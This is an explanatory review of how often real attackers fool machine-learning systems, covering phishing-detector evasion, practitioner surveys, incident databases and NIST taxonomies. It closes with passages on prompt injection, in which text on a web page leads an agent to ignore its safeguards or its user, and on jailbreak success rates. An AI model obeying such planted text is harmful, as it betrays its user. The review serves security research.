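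Problems in use can also begin before the model gives an answer. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how clinics in Thailand used a Google system that detects diabetic eye disease. The system sensibly rejected photographs that weren't clear enough to grade, but in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 pictures. Some clinics had no room dark enough to take good ones. Nurses could sometimes see that a rejected picture showed a healthy eye, but the procedure still called for sending the patient to a specialist elsewhere.

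## How often real attackers use adversarial inputs

The failures on roads and in hospitals were accidents, but laboratory attacks show that people could also cause errors on purpose. Fraudsters and spammers don't have to follow the rules of laboratory attacks. They can use any input that gets them what they want, and the easiest one is usually enough.

### Whether attackers need tiny changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with changes nobody would notice. They found no compelling example. The attacker in most laboratory work receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only within a small budget. Real attackers can often choose their own starting point, make obvious changes, or both:

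| What the attacker's input has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | None that they found compelling |
| Keep the content of a given original | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Seem innocent to people nearby | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and security guards |
| Deliver a message or perform a function | Spam, malicious software |
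| Nothing except cause the error | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

People watching a pirated match will put up with odd cropping. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow down in storms, so a car has to cope with missing ones. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer and be easier to deny.

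"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until one fails. Defences that lower ordinary accuracy make this easier. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's team trained against attacks got 12.7% of ordinary pictures wrong, compared with 4.8% for the same design with ordinary training. If someone submits ten random pictures, the defended network has a 74% chance of making at least one error, and the undefended one has a 39% chance.

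### Small changes as a test of reliability

The usual reply is that these errors reveal something about a network whether or not anyone exploits them. Gilmer and colleagues accept this, writing that such errors are "still just errors and are worth removing if possible". Small changes are also practical for testing. A picture that looks the same keeps its correct label, so a tester can check a network on huge numbers of new inputs without paying anyone to label them.

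Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both this paper and the one that introduced the fast gradient sign method, had intended small changes as an easily scored toy problem, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems. So far they mostly haven't. Gilmer's team took the MNIST network that had resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel well and let an attacker alter the background freely while leaving the digit legible, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts and without access to the network's internals.

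In the paper, Goodfellow's coauthors suggested that a network that is wrong on a larger part of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagreed, arguing that attackers care more about whether they can find an error easily, repeat it and reuse it on other networks. The fast gradient sign method finds errors that make up a vanishingly small part of the space, yet an attacker can use it to produce one on demand.

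### When a robust network is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, also separate the scientific value of laboratory attacks from the commercial question. They argue that most companies should not build robust networks, and support this with a simple cost model. Leaving out the cost of training, a robust network pays off if

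c_a · p · (accuracy gained on attacked inputs) > c_n · (1 − p) · (accuracy lost on ordinary inputs)

Here p is the share of inputs that are attacks, c_a is the harm from an error on an attacked input, and c_n is the harm from an ordinary error.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network described earlier is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the best ordinary network, and classifies about 75% of attacked pictures correctly. If attacks always fool the ordinary network and all errors are equally harmful, the robust network is the better choice only if at least 7% of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary error, one attack in about 1,300 inputs is enough. Those conditions may well hold for a bank, but almost certainly not for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

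p is fixed in the model, but people who find an attack that works will repeat it. Estimating p requires evidence about what attackers do.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Some of the best evidence comes from phishing pages, which imitate a well-known company's website to steal passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines the logs of a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to recognise such pages. For the 40 most imitated sites, the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. Two of the researchers looked through these pages for possible adversarial inputs and stopped when they had found 100, after about 4,600 pages.

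The roughly 4,500 uncertain pages that were set aside were simply unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo. Ordinary distribution shift was about 45 times as common among the uncertain pages as suspected evasion.

The team counted 147 uses of eleven simple tactics in the 100 suspicious pages, so some pages used more than one. Most involved a blurred, cropped, restyled or missing logo or company name. The team found no evidence that the attackers had computed gradients, but acknowledges that only the attackers could confirm this.

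The result is limited because human analysts reviewed only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. A gradient-based attack that worked perfectly would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the analysts would never have seen it. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tactics are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent. The 100 pages also don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many phishing pages the detector missed.

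Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, tested whether pages like these fool people. They took real phishing pages that had got past the stricter threshold of a commercial detector and showed a selection to 126 people, who didn't know the study was about phishing. Most of the pages the company supplied were crude, and participants easily recognised some of those they saw. Others deceived almost everyone, including computing experts. A detector's error therefore does the most harm when the page also fools people, which laboratory scores don't measure.

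Gradient attacks are also hard to carry out against real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer defence against spam. A spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked a post, and the outermost layer stops the rapid automated queries that many attacks rely on. The spammer could still practise on a substitute network, but that takes far more skill and computing power than blurring a logo.

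Determined experts can evade detectors without using gradients. In a 2021 competition, four teams altered ten phishing pages so that all seven detectors missed them, while keeping the pages' appearance the same. The winners, two security researchers, had planned to build copies of the detectors, but this would have taken too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of how web pages work. They used 320 queries and took all 42 days, while a lone competitor used 608 queries and finished within 12 days. Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, but this can be misleading.

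Most academic research on adversarial inputs has not focused on real attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used image data, 5% dealt with malicious software, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% included experiments on real systems.

### What practitioners report

Surveys could reveal attacks that never become public. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. Three organisations said they secured their learned systems against attack, 22 said they did not, and three gave no usable answer. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten named poisoning (tampering with training data)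 and only two named adversarial inputs. The interviews did not measure how many attacks had taken place.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, did ask about attacks. They recruited 139 practitioners through their own contacts, online communities and direct messages, and paid nobody. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Their descriptions reduce that number considerably:

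| What the 24 described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Too vague to classify, or no description | 9 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other security problems, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |

Two of the three evasion reports concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third concerned job applicants who sent in spam to work out the best strategy. No respondent clearly described a gradient-based attack.

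Grosse and colleagues also asked which protective measures organisations had. Their examples include documentation, fail-safe plans and procedures for responding to incidents, none of which makes a network more robust. The number of measures an organisation had was related to its past incidents, the risk it expected and how long it had used learned systems.

People who take an unpaid security survey probably know more about security than their colleagues do. Nine people declined because they felt they lacked knowledge or the topic didn't concern them, which suggests that the sample overstates awareness. Another declined because of confidentiality, and organisations that have been attacked have the most reason to do the same.

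Undetected attacks are a bigger problem. We would expect the survey to find 1.4 cases of deliberate evasion if 1% of the respondents' organisations had suffered it and always noticed, but also if 10% had suffered it and noticed one time in ten. One report of job applicants sending spam is compatible with either.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recruiting them at a 2023 conference and through a university's alumni network. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks, but a sample of 12 is too small to show how common attacks are or whether defences have improved since 2022.

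### Malicious cases and researchers' demonstrations

The number of attacks found in an incident database depends heavily on the search terms. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The word "evasion" gave two results and "adversarial machine learning" gave six. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) used broader keywords, such as "attack", and found 254 cases between 2018 and 2024. The database had grown by then, but a general word like "attack" also matches events in which nobody tried to fool a learned system.

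A single incident can have several reports. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four per incident. Much of the information comes from the news media, which rarely cover a spam message that gets through a filter.

Catalogues of attacks often mix crimes with experiments. The 2023 version of *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* reviews the cases in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on learned systems. Some had an obvious purpose for the attacker, such as the theft of tax money from a government and the evasion of a spam filter. In others, academics attacked a working product without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to. The altered stop signs described earlier are also demonstrations of this kind.

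Most malicious cases that researchers describe in any detail involve ordinary people experimenting by hand. Spammers misspell telltale words, and one of Grosse's respondents had seen users try different comments to learn what an abuse filter would catch, then share the results. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages by exploiting how it learned from conversations, which is closer to poisoning than to an adversarial input.

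A May 2026 paper on detecting network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, repeats a claim from earlier work that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. The paper includes no new search for cases, so it adds little to the evidence from 2022.

### Attacks on systems that act

Official attention has moved towards agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing websites or running programs. The first draft taxonomy of attacks from the standards institute NIST, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), covered machine learning in general and the security problems of learning from data. The March 2025 edition divided systems into predictive ones, such as classifiers, and generative ones, such as language models.

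The latest draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), appeared on 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST's announcement (2026) describes it as "focused on attacks on Agentic SI Systems" and mentions a new index of attacks on agents. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and the announcement uses it where the abstract of the 2025 edition had "AI". Evasion is still among the draft's keywords, alongside poisoning, privacy breaches and abuse. The draft draws on published research and conversations with experts, so its change of focus is evidence of what specialists worry about but doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

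Prompt injection is a prominent attack on language models, in which someone writes text that leads a model to ignore its safeguards or its user's wishes. An agent may come across the text on a web page while working on an unrelated task. Prompt injection fits the broad definition of an adversarial input, but the attacker does not have to start from an existing input or stay within a perturbation budget. It is therefore much closer to the attacks that Gilmer's team considered realistic than to an invisible change in a photograph.

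The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, from November 2025, compares developers' own tests of major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Success rates fell slightly over that period, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each succeeded about 7% of the time, which is enough for an attacker who can place the same text on many pages.

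Large companies now name these risks in their public documents. *Unmitigated?* (November 2026) quotes Mastercard on prompt injection and the energy company GE Vernova on poisoned data from suppliers. Such statements show that companies know about the attacks, but not how often they happen, because a company may list risks it has never encountered and leave out attacks it has experienced.
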